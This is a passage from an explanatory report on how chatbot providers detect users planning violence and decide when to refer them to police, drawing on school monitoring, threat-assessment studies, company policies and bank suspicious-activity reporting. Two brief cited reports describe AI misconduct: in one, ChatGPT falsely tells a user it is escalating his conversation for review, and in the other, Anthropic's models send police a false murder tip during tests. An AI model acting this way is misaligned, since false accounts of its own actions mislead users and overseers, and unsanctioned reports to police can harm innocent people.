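Two of the calculation's assumptions make the system look better than it is. One is that the 0.1% error rate applies once to each user, when software that scans every conversation has many chances to err. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, a harmless user with 100 independent conversations would have about a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. Across a billion such users, that is about 95 million people. The real number would be lower, because errors cluster among people such as crime writers. A provider that quotes an error rate has to say whether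 the rate is per message, per conversation or per user.

The assumption that reviewers can reject 99% of false flags is also doubtful. The false flags they see are the harmless conversations that look most like dangerous ones, so reviewers may misjudge them for the same reasons the software did. They also have to work quickly, because at ten minutes each, a million flags would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 95 full-time staff. If a million flags came every month, the provider would need more than 1,000 reviewers.

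### What school monitoring has found

American schools have used similar software to monitor children for years. Thousands of districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Associated Press). The companies don't disclose their error rates, but some districts have records.

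Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to data the AP obtained through a public records request. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. By Gaggle's account, trained safety professionals had already screened these alerts for false positives, though a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that the company outsources the work to contractors, according to the AI Incident Database.

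Precision of just over a third is much better than the 0.9% in the illustration. Most of the difference probably comes from the base rate. Gaggle looks for signs of self-harm, bullying and other problems that many teenagers have, and the officials were judging whether an alert deserved attention, not whether a student was about to kill someone. The Lawrence figures don't measure how well the software finds would-be attackers, and they don't include the students in trouble whom it missed.

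In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in a single year. At the district's arts school, the figure was about one in four. These numbers come from *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the AP and The Seattle Times republished by Value the Markets. One girl at the arts school had to see the principal because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. Creative writing may explain part of the gap between the arts school and the rest of the district, and many chatbot users also write fiction. The 0.1% false-positive rate in the illustration is a hundredth of Vancouver's alert rate.

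A counsellor in Vancouver defended even the false alarms because they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. That is a fair argument for a school, where an on-site counsellor responds, but a much weaker one for a chatbot provider whose only outside contact is the police.

The worst school cases involved jokes. In 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, wrote in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother told the AP that officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, and Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment". In another case, Snapchat's software detected a girl's joke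 about school shootings in a private story, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. The software correctly detected threatening words in both cases, but nobody seems to have worked out what the girls meant before the police came.

School software has also flagged students for visiting web pages with the text of Genesis or Romeo and Juliet, according to the Knight Institute, which litigates on free speech. An alert can do harm even if no one acts on it, because someone has to store the flagged material, which can then leak. Newsday reported that during the AP and Seattle Times investigation, reporters inadvertently received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could read without a password.

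There is also evidence that this monitoring helps, but it's hard to weigh. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle claims it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, a figure EFF dismisses because the company designed the measure. Some of these students may well have been in serious danger, but without a comparison group, no one can tell how many would have got help from a friend, parent or teacher anyway. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that Lawrence later replaced Gaggle with a similar product.

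### How often attackers reveal their plans

A detector that reads people's words can find only attackers who put something revealing into words. Research on past attackers suggests that many do. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 of the gunmen involved in 160 American shootings between 2000 and 2013 and found that 56% had revealed their violent intentions beforehand, which threat assessors call leakage. Signs of mental-health trouble (62%) and of problems with other people (57%) were about as common, according to ASIS International's *Portrait of a Shooter*.

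The US Secret Service has found similar patterns. The National Threat Assessment Center's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks by 180 people between 2016 and 2020. SDM's *U.S. Secret Services National Threat Assessment Center Releases Report* (2023) says that most of the attackers had caused relatives, classmates, co-workers or others to worry beforehand. Security Magazine's *Secret Service Report Details Themes Among Mass Attackers* (2018) reports that over three-quarters of attackers in 2017 had worried someone or made concerning communications. "Worrying someone" is a looser test than leakage, which probably explains some of the difference from the FBI's 56%.

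Attacks often come with warning signs, which is encouraging for supporters of provider reporting, but detection can't catch planners who reveal nothing to the chatbot. If only 56 of the 100 planners in the illustration revealed anything, and all 56 revealed it to the chatbot, software that caught 99% of them would flag about 55, and reviewers who kept 90% of those would refer about 50. Most of the attackers in these studies leaked their plans to people or alarmed people who knew them. Some would never have told a chatbot, while others might have told it more than they told anyone else, since someone planning an attack has practical questions and may think the conversation is private. The FBI's sample ends in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show which effect is larger.

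These studies also started with attackers and looked backwards, so they estimate how many attackers gave warning signs. A provider needs to know how many people who show those signs go on to attack. Millions of people have mental-health problems or quarrel with others and never attack anyone. To learn how well leakage predicts violence, researchers would have to follow people who had said similar things, including those who did nothing afterwards.

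### Tests on suicide risk and chatbot conversations

Providers have more experience detecting suicide risk than planned violence. Far more people consider suicide than plan a mass attack, so a flag for suicide risk is more likely to be correct, other things being equal. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from May 2026, found no AI company that sends such cases to the police. It also reports that a model's safeguards can become less effective as a conversation gets longer, which matters for violence as well.

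Few field results are available. Lurye reported that in Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. That ratio doesn't show how often the authorities were right to act, and a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the AP that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. Software can also fail to send an alert when it should. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported on research that found such failures.

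Laboratory results are more encouraging for the newest models. In *K-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated high-risk mental-health conversations, the strongest models responded supportively and assessed the risk of suicide, self-harm and domestic violence in detail, even when the danger emerged gradually. Performance varied across models and types of risk. The patients were synthetic, though the researchers found their language similar to that of real users of a chatbot. A model talking to a patient can also ask follow-up questions, which a classifier scanning logs cannot do.

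A closer test of violent language comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which used software to label messages in real chat logs from people caught up in delusions. Researchers then checked samples of the software's work. In a sample of 20 messages checked for users' violent thoughts, the software had labelled ten, eight of them correctly, and had missed none among the other ten. A related label, for replies in which the chatbot validated a user's violent feelings, was right only three times out of ten, despite long instructions to leave out fiction, games and metaphor.

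The software was right eight times out of ten at finding violent thoughts, which is much easier than finding people who will act on them. The absence of misses is also weak evidence because so few messages were checked. If violent thoughts appeared in 1% of the messages the software passed over, a sample of ten would contain none about 90% of the time.

Less explicit danger is harder to detect. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) tested whether software could spot chatbot conversations that were subtly escalating towards harm. It measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.59, and the paper's own best method scored 0.67. Llama Guard 3 is a small model from 2024, and providers' current reasoning models are much more capable, so they may do far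 better. This test, like the others, compared software's results with labels that people had given to text, and none of them checked a model's warnings against what users later did.

### Would more context solve the problem?

The best reply to the base-rate argument is that it treats detection as a single test, while a provider can combine many signals over months. School software often reacts to a phrase in a document, and a search engine may receive only a few words. Marple, who has also worked at Google, told the Times that a search for how to bomb something is "extremely cryptic", while a chatbot conversation has much more content. Livelsberger's questions are a good example of what that content can add.

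In principle, combining signals can overcome even a tiny base rate. If a signal is 100 times as common among users planning an attack as among harmless users, seeing it multiplies the odds that a user is planning one by 100. Three such signals, if they were independent, would raise the odds from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, and a fourth would make the user more likely than not to be planning an attack.

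But these signals often aren't independent. A thriller writer who asks about guns is also more likely to ask about school layouts and police response times, because all three are research for the same book. After the first question, the others add much less than a factor of 100. The most useful extra signals would be ones that fiction doesn't explain, such as a real person's name and address or evidence that the user has bought a weapon. Livelsberger's question about supplies on his actual route was one such signal. Providers can also lose context when a user opens a new account or changes provider, as happened when Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT.

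More context should help reviewers, possibly a lot, but only providers have the data to measure how much. They could test this by giving reviewers the same past cases in three forms: the flagged message alone, the whole conversation, and the user's full history. Some cases would involve users who later attacked someone, and the rest would involve users who said similar things but didn't attack anyone. Reviewers would see nothing written after the date of the original decision and wouldn't know how any case ended, because warning signs look obvious to anyone who knows that an attack followed.

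Measuring missed attackers is harder. With a base rate of 1 in 10 million, a provider would have to examine 10 million random accounts to expect to find one planner. It's more practical to check after each known attack whether the attacker had an account and whether the software had flagged it. The sample would stay small for years. If 30 attackers had used a service and its software had flagged 15 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 69%. This method also leaves out attacks that a referral prevented, so the provider would need police to report what they found after following up each referral.

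### Signs that a detector is failing

An operator or outside inspector doesn't have to wait years for those results. Several warning signs should show up much sooner:

- The provider learns about attackers from the news. OpenAI found Livelsberger's chats and Van Rootselaar's second account this way.
- The software flags the same account again and again and nothing happens. A lawsuit alleges that Google flagged one Gemini user's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it before he killed himself, according to Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*.
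- Old tools find danger in conversations that nobody escalated. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged messages ChatGPT had sent to a man during a long delusional episode. When the man tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review.
- Unread flags pile up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. The age of the oldest unread flag is a better measure than the average, because one neglected case may be the one that matters.
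- Reviewers dismiss test cases. Most real flags should be false, so a high dismissal rate proves nothing by itself, but reviewers who reject thousands in a row may stop reading closely. A provider can check by slipping realistic threats into the queue.
- Flags concentrate among people with an innocent explanation, as they seem to have done at Vancouver's arts school.
- The number of flags changes sharply after a software update, with no matching change in what users are writing.
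- The provider can say how many users it flagged or banned but has no estimate of how many dangerous ones it missed.

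## Deciding when a flagged conversation should go to the police

After software flags a conversation and a reviewer reads it, someone at the provider has to decide whether it is serious enough to report to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff decided that Van Rootselaar's conversations were not serious enough, though they could have decided differently under another threshold.

### The elements of a threshold

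Most thresholds for reporting depend on how severe the harm would be, how soon it might happen, whether anyone can tell who is at risk, and whether the user is preparing to act. The provider also has to choose who makes the decision and what information to send to the police.

Cheon and colleagues worked out which of these should be conditions for a referral. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. People write to a chatbot to get an answer, so the researchers assume that the company should use their words for that purpose and must justify any other use. They assume this on moral grounds and don't present it as a finding about what users expect.

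The acceptable exceptions draw on American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. The resulting eight criteria are divided into three grades. A referral that fails a required criterion can't be justified. One that fails a presumptive criterion needs a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. Failing a recommended criterion leaves the user less protected but doesn't rule the referral out.

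| Criterion | Condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| 2. Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgement | A human decides, on facts in the conversation, and the company has published the kinds of fact that count | Required |
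| 5. Recipient | Police receive only risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended |
| 6. Minimal information | The company discloses what types of data it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required |
| 7. Later use | The state separately controls use of the conversation itself to punish the user | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | The company publishes its criteria and procedures, and tells the user about a referral once the danger has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

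Considering how severe a harm is mainly helps keep theft and drug use out of police referrals. It does little to help reviewers of violent content decide which cases to refer, because a fantasy about a massacre involves severe harm whether or not the user means it.

An imminence test sorts cases better, but it misses attacks that are still months away. If an attack is hours away, police have something definite to prevent, and the referral is less likely to rest on guesswork. But the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew the date would have had to conclude in June 2025 that it wasn't imminent.

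All three American rules require imminence in some form, and a criterion found in all three usually gets the top grade. Cheon and colleagues graded imminence as presumptive instead, because a strict rule would miss a user who has obtained a weapon but set no date. They also graded human review as required, though none of the three rules mandates it. The grades therefore depend a good deal on the researchers' judgement, as they acknowledge.

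Officers know whom to protect when a target is identifiable. Only the California rules require an identifiable target, and in the study a place or a group is enough.

Preparation can justify an exception to the imminence and target requirements. A provider may refer a user who has named no victim or date if the chat shows concrete means and preparations, and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Preparation is good evidence because most people who fantasize about violence never buy a rifle or scout a building. However, a provider usually has only the user's word that they have a rifle.

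### OpenAI's test before and after

In June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary told the Canadian government in February 2026 that the criteria had become "more flexible", because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing its "target, means, and timing". In April OpenAI described the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

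Reviewers can now infer a risk from a conversation even if it doesn't contain a plan, which they previously had to find. Both versions of the policy use the words "imminent" and "credible", but when a conversation reveals no target, means or timing, reviewers must judge imminence from something else, such as the user's state of mind or how quickly the chats are getting darker. OpenAI has mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Its investigators also rate the overall risk using "structured criteria", which it hasn't published.

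The new test catches users who keep bringing up violence without laying out a plan, which is roughly how The Wall Street Journal described Van Rootselaar's first account. It also puts people who resemble them at risk of being reported. A man who rages about his former boss every night was fairly safe under the old test as long as he planned nothing, and so was a teenager obsessed with past school shootings. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get rid of intrusive violent thoughts may now look like a risk as well.

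The additional people a provider refers when it loosens its test are a better guide to the effect of the change than average precision. In one version of the earlier illustration, a strict provider referred 48 planners and 200 harmless users. Suppose it loosens its test and refers 60 planners and 1,000 harmless users. Precision falls from 19% to about 6%, but among the 812 additional people, only 12 are planners, or about 1 in 68. Preventing twelve attacks would easily justify 800 short, polite police visits to harmless users, but it's less clear that it would justify 800 armed raids, and the provider doesn't control which the police choose.

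O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so it may have been using the new criteria before the attack. She didn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A provider that lowers its threshold should review such accounts straight away, because any cases it missed are most likely to be among users it banned for violence but didn't report.

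Cheon and colleagues would loosen the test less than OpenAI has. They would still generally require an imminent threat and an identifiable target, but make an exception for concrete preparation. Other worrying users would get warnings, account restrictions and pointers to counselling. That would spare most of the people who could be reported under OpenAI's new test. But it might not have led to a report on Van Rootselaar in June 2025, because press coverage of her banned account describes violent scenarios and doesn't mention her buying a weapon or scouting the school.

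### Who should judge whether a threat is credible

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, thinks the police, not company employees, should decide what counts as a credible threat. One reason he gives in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted is that the company has a conflict of interest, because a referral can reveal that its own chatbot made matters worse, for instance by supplying "strategically valuable, illustrative scenarios" to someone talking about a mass shooting.

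Sean Zadig of Yahoo, by contrast, expects companies to research a user before reporting them, and his team includes people with law-enforcement backgrounds. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, warned that police can do little with reports that aren't "timely, relevant and actionable", which is a reason to screen carefully.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zadig also says that a company is "not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard" and should act even if the user may not be serious. And Marple's rule can't mean reporting every flagged user to the police, which would be a million people in the earlier illustration, so someone at the company has to screen the flags first.

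Reviewers should judge the conversation and leave most of the research into the person to the police. Reviewers can read the whole chat history and work out whether a murder plot belongs to a screenplay, while police can look up past calls to the address, criminal records and, in some places, registered firearms. A company that runs its own background checks will know more, but it is then investigating a customer without the rules that police must follow. It may also report someone with a criminal record for words it would have ignored from anyone else.

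Software shouldn't make the decision, at least for now. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during tests.

### What the provider sends

Cheon and colleagues recommend that a provider send police only the relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the user. Police who want more should have to get it through legal process. Otherwise a referral about one threat could include months of conversation about the user's marriage, health or debts.

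The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), citing police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed, reports that Anthropic gave officers identifying information, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses, in five cases that began in chats. But according to Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing for The American Prospect, when the company reported a man in August for threatening its chief executive, Dario Amodei, it refused to show police the messages, citing internal policy.

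Officers need a name to find a user, but they also need to read what he wrote, and the exchanges around it, to judge whether he meant it. If they have only the company's summary, they must either trust it or question him. Anthropic doesn't seem to always withhold the user's words, since the police report on a bomb threat in July quotes him at length.

### What six companies tell their users

A user can learn a provider's reporting threshold only from what the provider publishes. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and documents on government requests from six American companies, and analysed 27 of the documents. They checked these against every criterion except the seventh, which only the state can meet.

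| Company | When it may disclose | Who decides | What it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, in its safety notice; far more in its privacy policy | Trained staff | Personal data, including use of the service |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated | Inputs, outputs, actions and unspecified other information |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated | Personal information |
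| Meta | Seven kinds of situation, including emergencies, fraud and protecting its own property | Not stated | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | "Limited information" |
| xAI | Protecting the rights and property of the company and others, or anyone's personal safety | Not stated | Users' inputs and the chatbot's outputs |

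Google and xAI don't name the police or anyone else as the recipient of a report. None of the six providers requires an identifiable target or lists the facts that decide a referral. Five promise, with exceptions, to notify users when a government asks for their data, but none of the six promises to tell users after reporting them on its own initiative.

Meta and OpenAI are more specific about how they review alerts to parents and trusted contacts than about how they review reports to the police. Meta has promised that a person will check every flagged chat before it alerts a teenager's parents, but it makes no such promise about contacting the police. OpenAI aims to review alerts to a user's trusted contact in under an hour, but its notice on violence sets no time limit.

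OpenAI looks best in the table because of how Cheon and colleagues chose to read its documents. Its April 2026 safety notice covers only threats to others. Its privacy policy, updated in September, still lets it share data with governments to protect its rights or property, or when it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. OpenAI doesn't state which document prevails. The researchers gave priority to the specific notice, but if the general policy prevails, none of the six companies has narrowed its referrals to threats to life. The raters at first gave priority to the broad provisions. OpenAI could resolve this by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

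Three of the paper's four authors rated the companies independently, making 48 judgements each. They all agreed on 40 (83%) in the first round. They then settled which documents take priority and redid seven judgements, which raised agreement to 41 (85%). A two-to-one majority decided each of the rest.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. For 12 of the 48 judgements, the raters only had to see that no company mentioned an identifiable target or notice after a referral. They split on 7 of the 18 judgements about severity, advance notice or the amount of information sent, but on none of the other 30. They were also following guidelines from their own study, so their agreement can't show that the guidelines are sound.

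The study has other limits. It covers only American companies at one point in time, and the documents are uneven. For example, it found no law-enforcement policy for xAI and didn't review the version of xAI's Grok chatbot built into X. Most important, published policies can differ from practice. Anthropic doesn't promise in its documents that a person will review a case before referral, but a Florida arrest report describes a human review team at the company doing so.

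### Hard cases

*A named target and a new gun.* That arrest report concerns the woman who threatened a sheriff's office. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 27 September, the day after the threat, she wrote that she had a new gun. The threatened harm was grave, the target was a specific building, and she claimed to have the means. She gave no date, but a chat is unlikely to contain much stronger evidence of imminence than a threat followed within a day by news of a gun. The referral looks right under either of OpenAI's tests and under the criteria of Cheon and colleagues.

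The prosecution is harder to defend. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the woman faces a second-degree felony charge under a Florida statute on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat laws assume another person received the threat or could have seen it, and it's unclear whether words typed only to a chatbot qualify. They would have a judge review the case separately before the state could punish a user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use the conversation in the ordinary way as evidence of another crime. Without a safeguard like this, a company's report meant to prevent a shooting may mainly help convict the user for what she wrote.

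*Threats against the provider's staff.* Anthropic reported threats against its executives and employees to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal, and five of those reports concerned chats with Claude or customer support. On 29 July a user wrote that they were taking 20 pounds of explosives to the company's office that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. Anthropic went to the police the next day, and its analyst told them he didn't find the threat credible, because no attack had occurred.

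The August threat against Amodei followed a similar course. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the man claimed on a Friday afternoon to have bought an AR-15 rifle, and that Anthropic told police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended". The employee who spoke to officers said he wasn't worried for his own safety, but the company wanted the incident documented. The man later told the Standard he had been joking.

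Either these threats were imminent and Anthropic was too slow, or they weren't and would fail OpenAI's published test, though Anthropic's broader policy allows such reports. The same policy applies to users abroad. On 24 November a man in South Korea, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. The company passed his message and details to the FBI, which alerted Korean police. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026), on the Korean site iNews24, reported that officers came to his flat on 2 December with a special operations unit on standby. They found no explosives, decided he posed no danger and closed the matter at the scene. Police were still studying whether words written only to an AI could be punishable, according to *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026) in China's Global Times.

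Anthropic has reason to worry about violence. Brinsa cites press reports that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed. In June a user in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and judged the threat credible. The user told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do".

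A provider may report a threat against itself, as anyone may, but it can also look up the sender's name, address and past conversations, and the people doing so may be the ones he threatened. Anthropic's security staff keep track of what the company calls persons of interest, and Boguslaw reports that they monitor protests near its executives. He gives no example of the company searching activists' chats, but users have no way to check whether it does. A provider should use the same threshold for threats against itself as for threats against anyone else, and someone outside its security team should decide whether to report them.

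A novelist's chats can look more like planning than a real attacker's do, because a well-plotted thriller has a target, a weapon and a date. Counting these elements won't separate the two, so the reviewer has to look for details that fiction doesn't explain, such as a target who is a real person living near the user. If nothing outside the story points to an attack, the provider should leave the writer alone, however realistic the plot is. OpenAI's looser test makes this harder, because a reviewer no longer needs any such detail to make a referral.

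*A user with suicidal thoughts.* OpenAI's policy has been to keep self-harm cases from the police, and Cheon and colleagues found no sign that this has changed. The other five companies' documents don't rule out such referrals. There is a strong case for keeping police away, because suicide isn't a crime in most jurisdictions and people who fear forced intervention may hide their thoughts from those who could help. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending these cases to crisis support, or to emergency services that can reduce the risk. They don't make this a requirement, partly because HIPAA allows disclosure to the police.

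Some users are a danger to both themselves and others, as Van Rootselaar was. A provider that treats every suicidal user only as a self-harm case could miss the danger to others, so a threat to someone else has to take priority. But suicidal thoughts shouldn't count as evidence of such a threat, because that would make a police referral more likely for many people who endanger nobody else.

*A weapon but no target.* Buying a gun is often legal, and a user who mentions it may be a hunter. If the same user has written that he wants to kill people and has been checking when a shopping centre is busiest, the exception for preparation applies, even though he has named no victim or date. Under OpenAI's 2025 test, a reviewer might have had to decide against reporting him because the threat wasn't imminent. Cases like this are the best argument for having loosened that test, but the narrower exception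 would cover them without exposing users who are merely angry to a police report.

When a user seeks pathogen instructions, the possible harm is enormous, there may be no particular target, and an attack could be years away. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the Orlando radio station WDBO, Anthropic acknowledged that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments, but also to a more dangerous pathogen. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist with bad intentions but closed the accounts anyway.

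Closing an account on suspicion is defensible when leaving it open could lead to a pandemic and closing it would most likely just inconvenience a virologist. Reporting the user to the police requires stronger grounds, such as a stated wish to hurt people or signs of deception like a false laboratory affiliation. Imminence is the wrong test because a chatbot's help would come long before an attack. The report should go to an agency whose staff can tell vaccine work from weapons work, which a local police station probably can't.

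## What bank reporting shows about volume and usefulness

Chatbot providers are only starting to decide which customers to report. American banks have been legally required to file suspicious activity reports since 1996, and they can be fined for missing suspicious activity. Together with other financial businesses, they now send the Treasury millions of reports a year. Police use these reports a great deal, but more often to look up people they already suspect than to find new suspects.

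### From alert to filing

The Bank Secrecy Act at first relied on fixed rules. A bank must still file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. Criminals learned the rule and split their deposits into smaller sums, so the government added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which depends on the bank's judgement. The economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) that the authorities left the word "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers couldn't plan around it. This vagueness also leaves banks unsure what counts as suspicious.

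A SAR usually starts when monitoring software raises an alert, for example because a customer has made several deposits just under $10,000. An analyst looks into the alert and dismisses it or opens a case, and compliance staff decide whether to file. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out the legal test. A bank must file if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Act, or that the transaction is out of character and has no reasonable explanation.

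"Reason to suspect" covers things the bank should have noticed, and banks must also monitor their customers' transactions. Banks therefore can't reduce what they have to report by monitoring less, but a chatbot provider with only a duty to report could.

The bank has 30 days to file a report after it detects the facts that prompt it, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. In urgent cases, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also phone the police immediately. It keeps a copy for five years and continues to monitor the account.

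Federal law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported them, because a launderer who knew would move the money. The same secrecy prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistake. Takáts mentions a bank that falsely reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering. The press found out about that report, but most people who are falsely reported would never know. The law also protects the bank from lawsuits over its reports, so it risks little by filing a careless one.

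### Who can search the reports

The reports go to a database run by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 police, regulatory and national security agencies can search the database directly. They ran about 2.5 million searches in the year to September 2025, and federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems ran another 61 million.

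Bulk copies of the data are harder to control than the original. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that 11 agencies had bulk copies in 2019 and had given about 35,000 people access to them. FinCEN's own portal had about 14,000 outside users. FinCEN had no record of why it started sharing copies, hadn't documented its reviews of agencies' requests, and hadn't checked later whether the agencies still needed the data. It has accepted the audit's recommendations and says it will reassess each agency every five years. A clearinghouse for chatbot reports would need similar checks in place before it shared any copies.

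### How many reports police use

Financial businesses filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs in the 2025 fiscal year. SAR filings were up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks and credit unions appear to file about half the SARs. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) attributes 2.19 million to them for the calendar year. Money transmitters, casinos, securities firms and others file the rest.

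Banks complain that most of this work is wasted. The best-known evidence is *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by their own lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19 banks, law enforcement followed up on about one alert in 625. The banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering work, which includes much more than SARs.

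Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2017 that authorities in the EU further investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports, a share that hadn't changed since 2006.

Defenders of the system reply that follow-up rates leave out most uses of the reports. An investigator who finds what he needs in the database has no reason to call the bank. According to GAO, FinCEN said in December 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. The FBI runs software over every report, searches each month for new ones that bear on open cases, and emails the results to its agents. A report that nobody acted on can become useful years later, when its subject turns up in another investigation.

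That is a good answer to the 4% figure, but the defenders' numbers can also overstate how useful the reports are. A report counts as "reviewed" if somebody opened or downloaded it, whether or not it helped. GAO's survey of six federal agencies found that 72% of staff who conducted investigations used SARs, CTRs or similar reports. Among those who used them to start investigations, 93% found reports relevant to identifying new suspects, but this includes people who found them only "occasionally".

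Figures from the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators come closer to separating the two uses. FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the cases these investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank report associated with the main suspect, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. About nine-tenths of that 11.7%, or roughly one investigation in ten, began with a SAR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, treats the 11.7% as evidence that the system works badly, and says it has been getting worse for four years.

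One investigation in ten is a respectable contribution for a tip system, but the figure doesn't account for the millions of reports it took. The 88.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because two-thirds of the main suspects had a currency transaction report (CTR). Banks file CTRs for large cash transactions, so anyone who runs a busy restaurant might have one too.

Bank reports also seem less useful against violence than against money crimes. In fiscal 2025, the FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime, and 47.6% of those into organized drug crime, to a SAR or CTR. The figure for international terrorism was 15.1%, the lowest of the five programmes FinCEN lists.

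Reports that depend on someone's judgement get much more attention than those triggered by a fixed rule. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that police had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023. FinCEN's figure for suspicious activity reports (SARs) is 60%. That figure covers a different period and perhaps a looser kind of review, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. A chatbot law that required a report whenever a user typed certain words would produce reports similar to CTRs.

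Nobody can say which reports were worth filing, because their results haven't been properly tracked. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that police agencies largely don't collect data on how they use the reports or what difference they make, so FinCEN can't give banks full feedback. A compliance officer may file reports for years without learning which ones helped.

### Why banks cry wolf

Greg Baer (2017), in *Greg Baer Testimony*, told a House committee on behalf of the banking industry that compliance officers have "powerful incentives" to file as many SARs as possible. If a customer turns out to be a criminal, an earlier report protects the bank. Takáts had already worked out this incentive for defensive reporting in a formal model with five steps:

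1. A transaction is either money laundering, with probability α, or legitimate.
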